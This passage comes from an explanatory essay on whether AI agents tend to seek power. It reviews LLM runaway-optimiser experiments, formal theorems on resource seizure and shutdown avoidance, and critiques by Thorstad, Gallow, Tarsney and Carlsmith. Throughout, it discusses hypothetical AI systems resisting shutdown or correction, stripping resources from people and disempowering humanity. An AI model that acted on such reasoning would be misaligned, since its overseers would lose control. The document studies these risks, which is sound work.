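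Another task had no targets, but each of two resources brought smaller rewards the more of it the model had already collected. The model could harvest ten units a step in total, so the best policy was to keep the two amounts roughly equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split, drifted towards the first resource, and harvested only that one from the 11th step. It finished with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second, when an even split would have given it 615 of each. An explicit hint about balancing improved the results, but in one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini still abandoned one resource after five steps.

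The remaining task tested whether the models would let a renewable resource regrow. One model harvested too much and the other too little. A drive to maximise doesn't explain the under-harvesting.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, say that some runs succeeded to the end, but a model that began to fail usually didn't recover. They suggest that training may have taught the models to add up goals with fixed weights, or to treat more as better when unsure. They also suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent answers. Copying fits the runs that repeat the same harvest for 90 steps, and would need no hidden goal. It fits less well with the run in which consumption kept rising, unless the model was copying the increase.

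*BioBlue* reports selected runs and no overall failure rates, so it shows that this drift happens but not how often. The models also could not acquire anything beyond what the task offered, and there was no other user to exclude. The runs are evidence that a language model can lose track of a cap it was told about. Bostrom's machine has a different problem, since its cap stays in place while it keeps checking its 32 paperclips.

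## What do the mathematical models prove?

The wheat farm, the chess robot and the paperclip machine each have a single goal, chosen to make a point. Two mathematical models cover many goals at once. In one, a perfect planner takes resources from any region it doesn't care about, provided the resources let it do better elsewhere. In the other, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does best by staying in operation. Neither model includes people with goals of their own. The mathematics isn't in dispute, but people disagree about how far the results apply to machines that anyone might build.

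### A universe divided into regions

In the model universe of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, each region i has a state sᵢ, and the agent's utility is the sum of what it gets from the final states of all n regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent puts there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. Almost anything can count as a resource, including technology. The model can represent space travel, for instance, by giving the agent's actions no effect on a distant region until the agent has acquired and used up whatever the journey requires.

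Uᵢ is constant for an agent that is indifferent to region i. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that yields new resources without any lasting loss. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make but later collect more. A plan that needs no resources to start is a *free lunch*.

Let u be the best result the agent can get outside region i without using any of region i's resources. Suppose that a cheap lunch in region i would supply everything the agent needs for a plan b outside it. The main theorem is that, for an agent indifferent to region i,

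if U(b) > u, every optimal strategy takes resources from region i.

In the proof, a strategy that takes nothing from region i gets at most u in the other regions, plus a constant for region i. Combining the cheap lunch with plan b gets more than u in the other regions, plus the same constant. So a strategy that takes nothing from region i can't be optimal.

If the new resources are of no use to the agent, taking them doesn't hurt it, so at least one optimal strategy takes them. The agent might equally well choose an optimal strategy that doesn't.

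Benson-Tilsen and Soares then extend the theorem to an agent that cares about region i. Write Δ for the largest difference that the state of region i can make to the agent's utility. If

U(b) > u + Δ

every optimal strategy still takes resources from region i. A little concern for a region therefore doesn't protect it when its resources are valuable enough elsewhere.

### Three bits for the town

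Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. It tries to get as many 1s as possible, and may give more weight to 1s in some regions than in others.

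Suppose there are two regions, a farm and a town, with three bits each. The farm starts as 000 and the town as 010. The agent values each 1 on the farm at 1 and is indifferent to the town.

If the agent leaves the town alone, it can burn one of the farm's bits and use the energy to change another to a 1. Burning the third bit would give it more energy but leave no bit to use it on, so u is 1. If it burns the town's three bits instead, it can change all three of the farm's bits to 1s, so u is 3. Every optimal strategy therefore takes energy from the town, and in this example it takes all of it.

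Now suppose each 1 in the town is worth w to the agent. The agent can finish with at most three 1s however it uses the six bits, so it puts all its 1s where they are worth more.

| Value of a 1 in the town | Farm at the end | Town at the end | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, if the agent leaves the town alone | X10 | 010 | 1 |
| 0 | 111 | XXX | 3 |
| 0.9 | 111 | XXX | 3 |
| 2 | XX0 | 111 | 6 |

The state of the town can make a difference of at most 3w, so the extended theorem applies if 3 > 1 + 3w, that is, if w is less than two thirds. But the agent strips the town whenever w is less than 1, so the theorem's condition is sufficient for the agent to take something, but not necessary.

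The bottom row of the table may be the most worrying, because an agent that gives the town a high weight still ruins it if the townspeople like the pattern 010. The agent wants 1s, whatever the townspeople like. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, whatever its weights, this agent doesn't leave the town alone. That is true in the Bit Universe, where every agent wants 1s. But an agent whose utility for the town was highest at 010 could leave it unchanged. They doubt that designers would build such an agent by default, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. That is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem.

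### Whether designers could choose better weights

The philosopher David Thorstad finds the results about indifference unsurprising. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he compares the agent's indifference to people with his own indifference to the welfare of the coffee beans he grinds every morning. Designers choose the weights, so he expects them to give a high weight to the region where people live. But a high weight may not be enough, because the agent also has to value the right thing there, as the example of the town that ends up as 111 shows.

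Thorstad also suggests some simple fixes. The agent could estimate the probability that people would judge a plan not to be catastrophic, and multiply the plan's utility by that probability. If the agent estimates this probability at 0.1 for stripping the town, the plan's utility falls from 3 to 0.3, below the 1 that the agent gets by leaving the town alone. But if stripping the town had a utility of 30, the result would be 3, and the agent would go ahead. Thorstad's other suggestion, to ignore every plan whose probability is below some threshold, would prevent this however high the plan's utility was.

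A threshold seems better, but it protects people only if the agent's estimates are good and nobody can mislead the people whose judgement it is estimating. Thorstad accepts that these proposals are open to many replies, but he objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares would have to show that such simple fixes fail, and that their theorems don't help with this.

### A perfect planner with no rivals

The theorems depend on strong assumptions, including that the agent always finds the best possible strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares say makes it more or less omniscient. A real system has to search with limited time and information, and it might never find the plan that strips the town. Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim only that a powerful system that roughly maximises utility would very likely carry out such a plan if it could work out how.

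The model also has only one agent. Other people can appear only as part of how a region changes, like the weather, and the agent has to be able to predict what they will do. The regions affect each other only through the resources that the agent moves between them, so smoke from the farm can't drift over the town. The agent is also outside the model's universe, which makes threats to its survival awkward to model.

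The definition of a cheap lunch matters even more. If the townspeople would destroy more than their region could supply, taking its resources would leave the agent with a lasting loss, and the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether seizing resources is better than trading for them. It shows what follows if seizing them is worthwhile, which is close to what Omohundro had already argued in words. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that the theorems "will seem trivial" to people who find Omohundro's arguments obvious. The model is still useful because it shows which assumptions a critic has to reject.

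### How to measure power

The other model comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), in which Turner, Smith and colleagues work out which actions are best across a large range of goals, without assuming that the agent is indifferent to anything. The model is a Markov decision process, which is standard in reinforcement learning. The agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward R(s) each time it visits state s, with rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward.

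Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s) be the most discounted reward that an agent could collect from state s onwards if its reward function were R. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E is the average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, as otherwise the figure would grow without limit for a very patient agent.

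Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room. From the room, it can go to one of two end states, left or right, and stay there forever. The reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

After shutting down, the agent gets the same reward r at every later step. The discounted rewards add up to γr / (1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front of the formula gives r. The average value of r is one half, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. From the room, the agent can choose whichever end state has the higher reward. The larger of two such rewards is two thirds on average, so the room has a POWER of 2/3. If the room led to nine end states, its POWER would be 9/10.

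For a very patient agent, only the state where it settles matters. Shutdown, left and right are equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best for one third of random reward functions. If the room led to 99 end states instead of two, shutdown would be best for only one in 100.

### What "most reward functions" means

These fractions are based on random rewards, but nobody chooses an AI system's goal at random. Turner and colleagues therefore state their results in a way that doesn't depend on any particular distribution. They define a reward function's *orbit* as the set of functions produced by rearranging its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action is better than another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many functions favour it as favour the other.

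*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. The paper assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. The same numbers can be used for the choice between shutdown and the room.

| Shutdown | Left | Right | Best outcome |
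|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Left |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Shutdown is best in two of the six rows. Any three different numbers would give the same result, because each row where shutdown is best has two matching rows, one with the values of shutdown and left swapped and one with the values of shutdown and right swapped.

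Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose one action leads to a set of futures that contains a copy of every future that another action leads to, with the states relabelled, and the agent can't reach either set in any other way. The action with more futures is then optimal for most reward functions, however much the agent discounts future rewards. The copy has to match step by step. The choice between shutdown and the room doesn't quite meet this condition, because the agent shuts down at once but spends a step in the room before it reaches left. If shutting down also took an extra step, left would be a copy of shutdown, and right would be an extra option.

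A related theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, an average that one extra step doesn't change. For any given state, most reward functions lead these agents to settle elsewhere if they can. Since an agent can't leave shutdown, they tend never to enter it.

The result is less sinister than it sounds, because it holds for any single state in which an agent could remain. Turner and colleagues point out that most reward functions also give an agent reason not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room. By the same reasoning, most give it reason not to stay forever in one particular state in which it rules the world. An agent could still pass through either state on the way to another.

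Gaining POWER isn't always optimal either. In one small example from the paper, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

POWER also doesn't depend on whether an agent knows how to use its options. Turner and colleagues point out that one of your possible policies picks the winning lottery ticket, but that it would be odd to say you have the power to win. They suggest a version of the measure that covers only policies the agent could find. Suppose a left-hand door leads to two end states and a right-hand door to three, but two of those three are almost impossible to find. For a perfect planner with random rewards, POWER is 3/4 after going right and 2/3 after going left. For an agent that doesn't know about those two states, it is only 1/2 after going right. A real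 agent seeking options might therefore do the opposite of what the theorem predicts.

### The conjecture about resources

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". This is much closer to the argument about maximisers, but they don't prove it. Their model has no resources that can run out and no second agent that could lose anything. They say they don't yet understand formally when, or even whether, seeking POWER tends to disempower others, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

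Turner makes a bolder claim in the abstract of his 2022 thesis. He argues that most goals conflict with ours, so the theorems suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction" after deployment.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model an agent that takes resources from a region where people might live, but they have to assume that the agent cares little about what happens there. Turner and colleagues don't need that assumption, but their model has no other agents to take resources from. The two results can't simply be combined to prove the conjecture. A proof would need a model with several agents and a shared supply of resources, and some account of which goals the agents are likely to have.

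### Agents that aren't optimal

Very few real agents follow optimal policies, so Turner and Tadepalli look for a weaker condition, which they call *retargetability*, that leads to the same tendency. Suppose a method of making decisions has an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The method is retargetable from outcome A to a set of outcomes B if, whenever it chooses A, rearranging the setting would make it choose something in B instead.

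If there are n such rearrangements for every setting that leads to A, and they never produce the same new setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example, A is death and B contains the cherry and the apple, so n is 2. On the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five actions, one of which is "down". If an agent takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, then in each orbit at least four times as many settings lead it to choose one of the other four actions as lead it to choose "down".

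Not every decision-maker is retargetable. An agent that dies whatever its setting can't be steered towards the fruit. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more powerful training methods will be more retargetable, because developers want to direct the same method at many tasks. This seems right, as a method that can't be steered wouldn't be very useful.

However, the condition also covers an agent that ignores its rewards and picks one of the three outcomes at random. This agent survives two thirds of the time because two of the outcomes involve survival, but most people wouldn't say it was seeking power. The theorem predicts how often an agent will end up with more options, but that isn't enough to show that the agent would work to get or defend them.

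Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the argument. Suppose an agent that never encountered an off switch in training now finds one. Many different goals would have earned it exactly the same rewards so far, because they differ only in the rewards they assign to states it has never visited. Krakovna and Kramar show that swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state, one the agent can keep returning to, leaves every training reward unchanged.

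The swap works because, in the model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward that repeats forever is worth ten times as much as one received once. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 5 for shutdown and 0.2 per step for staying in a workshop. Shutdown is worth 5 and the workshop is worth 2, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 0.2 and the workshop worth 50, so the agent stays on.

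Many goals that favour staying on still do so after the two rewards are swapped. If a goal gives 3 for shutdown and 1 per step for the workshop, the agent prefers ten steps in the workshop by 10 to 3. After the swap, it prefers them by 30 to 1. But if the rewards are positive, the swap makes every goal that favours shutdown favour staying on instead.

This is an improvement, since it counts only goals that fit the agent's training. But it still gives those goals equal weight. Training might heavily favour some of them, perhaps including goals that make an agent accept being switched off.

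### When one player's power is another's loss

Jacob Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, extended POWER to games with several players. A player's POWER is the best result it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, given how everyone else plays. Stavrianos considered constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only if others lose.

Suppose a chess win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a draw counts as a win for black, so the players' rewards always add up to zero. When two beginners play each other, each has a POWER of 1, because each could win by playing perfectly against the other's mistakes. Their total POWER is 2, although only one of them can win. If both played perfectly, their total POWER would be zero.

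Stavrianos proved that when players' rewards always add up to the same total, their combined POWER is never less than that total. The two are equal only when every player responds as well as possible to the others (a Nash equilibrium). So as players get better, they lose the POWER that came from each other's mistakes, and eventually one can gain POWER only if another loses it.

That supports part of the conjecture that powerful agents would compete, but only for agents with completely opposed interests. The wheat farm isn't a constant-sum game, because a broken dam would leave both the agent and the town worse off. Stavrianos suspects that players with the same rewards could all have as much POWER as possible at once. How much one agent's power threatens another's therefore depends on how far their goals conflict, so it matters what goals AI systems will have.

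### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering people

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues support the wrong claim. People who fear a catastrophe need to show that AI agents are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. If agents tend to avoid shutdown, that helps to explain why people might fail to stop an agent already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try.

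The formal measure of power doesn't fill this gap, because an agent may seek POWER to pursue any goal, including Thorstad's examples of saving the whales and drinking green tea. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

The best reply is that people control the off switch, so an agent with a reason to stay on has some reason to limit what people can do to it, just as the wheat-growing agent had a reason to protect its reservoir. But it might only need to copy itself or behave well enough that nobody wants to turn it off. To show that it has a reason to disempower everyone, we need further assumptions about how determined people are to stop it and how much it would lose by fighting them. Thorstad is right that the theorems don't supply these assumptions.

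### Dreamland

Thorstad next argues that the theorem also applies to harmless behaviour. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless inside its own computer, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, so by the theorem, entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

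Suppose the room still leads to two end states, but shutdown now leads to 98 states, in any of which the agent could settle. With independent random rewards, shutdown would be the best choice for a very patient agent in 98 per cent of cases. A designer could apparently solve the shutdown problem by adding enough states that the agent can reach through shutdown.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive options. If they accept the result, the danger has an easy fix. If they say that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting 40 sheep and counting 41, they can no longer treat each state as a separate chance of a high reward. But the original argument about shutdown treated the states outside shutdown that way.

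A defender could reasonably choose the second option. An agent that learned its goals by growing wheat would probably care about differences between fields and not about differences between sheep. If all 98 states of Dreamland had the same reward, there would be only three rewards to compare, and Dreamland would be best one third of the time, just as shutdown was. This supports the conclusion, but it relies on a claim about what agents learn to care about, because the theorem alone is compatible with both 98 per cent and one third.

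### Rearranged goals and real ones

Thorstad also argues that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its rewards, because the agent acts on the rewards it has, even if most rearrangements of them would make a different action best.

Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady in the street. Suppose he values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, and helping her is best in only six. It would be absurd to conclude that he is probably about to commit a crime, or even that he was lucky to end up with decent values. His upbringing made some assignments far more likely than others, and he expects that a capable machine's training could do the same.

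Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some rearrangements may be much more likely than others in practice. Their claim that an arbitrary reward function probably encourages power-seeking applies only if you know nothing else about the function. Krakovna and Kramar offer a stronger reply, because the goals they compare would all have passed the same training. Similarly, knowing that someone grew up without meeting any old ladies might not tell you how they would treat one. But a person can learn kindness elsewhere and apply it to old ladies, and Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't show how often a machine would generalise in this way.

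### Turner's own doubts

Turner has since become sceptical too, though he mainly doubts whether rewards are goals at all. Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that although reward changes a network during training, it doesn't ensure that the trained network will try to maximise reward in new situations. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may come to like sitting, or its owner, as well as biscuits. A note now attached to Stavrianos's article also warns that treating reward functions as goals can "seriously damage your ability to understand how AI works". If so, rearranging the rewards isn't the same as rearranging the goals of the agents that training produces.

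Turner has also rejected counting possible goals as a way of predicting what training will produce. Of all the functions that fit a thousand examples of addition, the vast majority get other sums wrong. If you counted functions, you would expect a neural network trained on those examples to fail on almost any new sum. Yet networks often do learn to add, because training strongly favours some functions over others. This is a serious problem for any argument that moves directly from "most goals" to "most trained agents", including those based on Krakovna and Kramar's result or the earlier ones. Training could also favour dangerous goals, so the objection isn't evidence that trained agents will be safe.

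Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between Thorstad and the people Thorstad criticises. Tarsney thinks the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but often fails to predict what an agent will do, because many options can't be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose an agent could take control of either a bank or a laboratory. The bank would be more useful for some goals and the laboratory for others, so knowing that the agent wants power doesn't tell you which it will choose.

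Tarsney expects the prediction to work better when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that controlled everything would have both the bank and the laboratory, so total control would be at least as useful as either one for almost any goal. No AI system has yet had that option, so the prediction is hardest to test in this case.

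## Does being useful for most goals mean it will be pursued?

Something can be useful for almost any goal without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The money would help him get what he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try, because he values his time more and would probably fail.

Thorstad divides the thesis of instrumental convergence into three claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

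1. Some things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. They are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad objects to Bostrom's inference from what is useful for a goal to what an agent will pursue, because an agent can have several goals and may not sacrifice the others for that one.

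Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the claim that something is useful for most goals requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Bostrom writes of raising the chance that a goal is realised. This account fits the goal of proving a theorem better than the goal of growing as much wheat as possible, which no harvest completes.

### Why Thorstad would not rob a bank

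Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He might occasionally compromise these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. Robbing a bank is a much smaller crime than taking permanent control of humanity, which most people wouldn't want to do even if they could.

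In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes the same point about survival. Staying on may help an agent with one goal and set back another, so you can't tell whether it will resist shutdown without knowing all its goals and their weights. Suppose a farming machine values both wheat and doing what the townspeople ask, and they ask it to switch itself off. If it stayed on, it would gain 10 units of value from the extra wheat but lose 30 by ignoring the request, so it switches off. If it would lose only 5 by ignoring the request, it would stay on.

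A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has no competing values like those that stop Thorstad from robbing a bank.

Thorstad accepts that the argument could be completed by assuming that agents don't value human welfare for its own sake, or that their other goals often outweigh it. He calls these strong premises that need their own support. The bank example therefore shows why the argument about maximisers needs premise 4, but it doesn't refute that argument.

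### Carlsmith's argument for power-seeking

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) gives a longer argument that doesn't assume the agent has only one goal. It has six premises about the years up to 2070. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at an affordable price and will have strong incentives to do so. Building agents with acceptable goals will be much harder than building agents that have bad goals but still look attractive to use. Some of these badly designed agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power, and that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

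Instrumental convergence supports the premise about seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its goals makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but the system isn't trying to gain power over anyone. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to work out how to supply its favoured town better, or resisted being removed from the grid.

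Carlsmith expects that, by default, a system with bad goals will seek power if it makes plans and understands its own situation well. Power helps a system achieve its objectives "almost by definition", and such a system could recognise this.

Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. The grid system might plan cleverly to favour one town and never consider plans that involved gaining power, perhaps because training had discouraged them. But it would have to keep overlooking helpful plans that it could understand, which he calls "a delicate dance".

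Most people can plan but don't spend their lives gathering power. Carlsmith explains this apparent counterexample by arguing that, for most people, the returns are too low. Hardly anyone devotes their life to starting a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. How people behave when power is hard to get is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would behave if it could get power easily.

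Gallow thinks we shouldn't assume that gaining power would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. A drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is already making a claim about the agent's desires. This is a fair point about an agent whose desires are unknown, since it might, for example, hate crossing streets. It has less force against a maximiser, for which the only drawback is losing some of the quantity it maximises. A chess robot that can break into a data centre in an hour gives up fewer games than one that needs a month, so greater skill does reduce what it loses by acquiring computing power.

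Carlsmith himself has doubts about this part of the argument, which he lists among his "top candidates for ways that the abstractions employed might mislead". A system might plan well enough for people to call it an agent, but not consistently enough to seek power whenever power would help.

### How wrong a goal has to be

Nobody expects developers to get an AI system's goals exactly right, but Thorstad argues that small mistakes don't make an agent dangerous. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea, for example, would have no obvious reason to disempower anyone. He describes two kinds of mistake that would be bad enough to make an agent dangerous. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm.

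A mistake with a small weight can still be a large one, though. Suppose a system values each cup of green tea people drink at 1, with no limit on the total, and values people's freedom at 100 trillion. If it could force eight billion people to drink ten extra cups a day, the extra tea would be worth 80 billion a day and would outweigh their freedom after 1,250 days, or less than three and a half years. The system would still need to keep people alive to drink the tea.

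The result would be different if the system also valued freedom by the day. At 100 billion a day, freedom would always be worth more than the tea. It would also always be worth more if the system cared less about each further cup, so that the total value of tea never passed 100 trillion. The danger comes from adding up a quantity without limit and comparing it with something that has a fixed value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about an agent that cares a little about a region involves the same comparison.

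Thorstad doubts that training will produce mistakes this serious in advanced systems. Most known examples involve simple systems. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations, and points out that any current language model can explain why hoarding the keys would be a mistake.

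Thorstad also tried an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

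This is some evidence that telling a language model to have a single goal doesn't turn it into a maximiser. It is weak evidence about what a powerful agent would do, because the model was answering a question and had no opportunity to infect patients. Under the orthogonality thesis, a machine could fully understand our moral reasons without acting on them.

### What an agent with random desires would choose

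Gallow grants much of what the argument requires. He assumes that a superintelligent agent has desires and that, unless people design them carefully, we should treat them as randomly selected from all possible desires. He then asks whether we could still predict any of the agent's choices.

In Gallow's model, the agent gives a number to every way the world could turn out. We expect the same number on average for each outcome, and each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. Learning one number doesn't help us predict the others. When the agent has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. So it is no more likely to prefer a complete plan that includes seizing a town's reservoir than one that leaves the reservoir alone.

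With three or more options, the agent tends to favour those that leave less to chance. Suppose option A leads to one known outcome, while B and C each have four equally likely outcomes, all different. The agent's expected utility for B or C is the average of four random numbers, which is less likely than a single number to be very high or very low. A is therefore the most likely of the three to be best, and also the most likely to be worst. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, A is best about 40 per cent of the time, and B and C about 30 per cent each.

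Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. Becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent. A plan to eliminate humanity might also be hard to predict, since it could depend on how people fought back.

The agent also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will later choose between two prizes, a and b, and could first change its desires so that it would certainly choose a. It could then change its desires and get a, keep them and get a, or keep them and get b. Each of these three results is equally likely to be the one it values most, and two of them require keeping its desires, so it keeps them two thirds of the time.

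The remaining bias is towards having more choices later. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and an agent that reaches the last one must take it, the first prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten. An agent with random desires therefore waits on the first day 90 per cent of the time.

This need not favour survival or resources, and Gallow gives a case where it leads an agent to risk death. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose it can play up to ten rounds and is equally likely to plan on any number from zero to ten. Only one of these 11 plans takes the safe option immediately, so the agent has a ten in 11 chance of playing at least one round.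 If it plans to play all ten, its chance of survival is about 16 per cent.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, an agent could be very unlikely to exterminate humanity even if it is slightly more likely to do that than to take up gardening.

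### Adding a machine to the model

None of Gallow's cases includes an action that makes the agent better at getting things done later, such as buying a faster computer. Suppose an agent could start work by hand and then make one of two products, or spend the first day building a machine and then make one of 18 others. It has 20 complete plans. The agent is equally likely to prefer any plan that uses the machine or any plan that doesn't when the two are compared as a pair, as Gallow proved. But there is a 90 per cent chance that the best of the 20 plans begins with building the machine.

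Bostrom's argument about resources concerns that first step. He needs to show that many of the best plans start in the same way, not that an agent will prefer one particular plan with a machine to one particular plan without it.

Gallow can accept this example, because building the machine gives the agent more choices later, as waiting for a prize does. But he could add that building it may leave more to chance, since machines can break down and owners can sue. The two biases he describes would then conflict, and his general results don't settle which is stronger. He assigns no probabilities to the decisions a real agent might face, so he can't say how often resources would give it more choices.

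Now suppose the machine makes each choice more productive without adding any choices. The agent can grow 10 or 11 tonnes of wheat by hand, or 100 or 110 with the machine. If its desires for the four harvests are independent, it builds the machine only half the time, because it might love 11 tonnes and hate 110. An agent that wants as much wheat as possible builds the machine every time.

A maximiser's desires are about as far from independent as they could be. Once you know it prefers 11 tonnes to 10, you know it prefers 110 to 100. Gallow's results therefore count against predictions about agents whose goals are completely unknown, but have little bearing on an agent we know to be a maximiser.

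### Power without a complete ranking

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney also starts with random goals but reaches a more favourable result for resources. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. The paper assumes that swapping the values of any two outcomes gives an equally likely goal, that no kind of goal is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. It doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

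Suppose that if an agent does nothing, three outcomes have probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. A new resource would let it move up to five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Whatever the agent wants, it could then make a better outcome slightly more likely and a worse one slightly less likely. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals would almost certainly choose a position that improves its options in every direction like this. It would even accept a small risk to reach that position.

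Money, energy and computing power may sometimes work this way. Tarsney admits that this is quite idealised, because nearly every real choice rules out some other option.

This is consistent with Gallow, because the two models differ in what an agent can care about. In Tarsney's example, the agent cares which outcome it gets but not how it got there. Gallow allows it to care about the whole history, including how it spent its time. If its desires were random, the pi machine might dislike interrupting its calculations to seize a power station, even if this would lead to more digits. It could not have that dislike if it wanted only as many digits as possible.

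Tarsney proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power, using a choice between two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One device would let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another would let it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the expected utility of each device for two agents.

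| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An easy-to-please agent dislikes only one outcome and wants protection from it. A hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the only outcome it likes. Tarsney shows that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose.

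The problem disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table could then get a utility of 1. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as good, because having slightly less control lowers an agent's expected utility only slightly.

But an agent must also consider what it would lose if it failed. Suppose each agent already has the device that suits it better, and a failed attempt at absolute power would leave it with nothing. The hard-to-please agent would make the attempt if its chance of success were above 25 per cent. The easy-to-please agent would never have a reason to try, because it can already be certain of a utility of 1. If it had only the other device, it would try only if its chance of success were above 92 per cent.

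The thesis therefore predicts less about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't come close to absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky and can rule out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

One agent's power doesn't necessarily reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. If they instead wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could get their choice only if the others couldn't block it. So Tarsney's results about seeking power don't by themselves show that agents will seek to disempower others.

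### The timing problem

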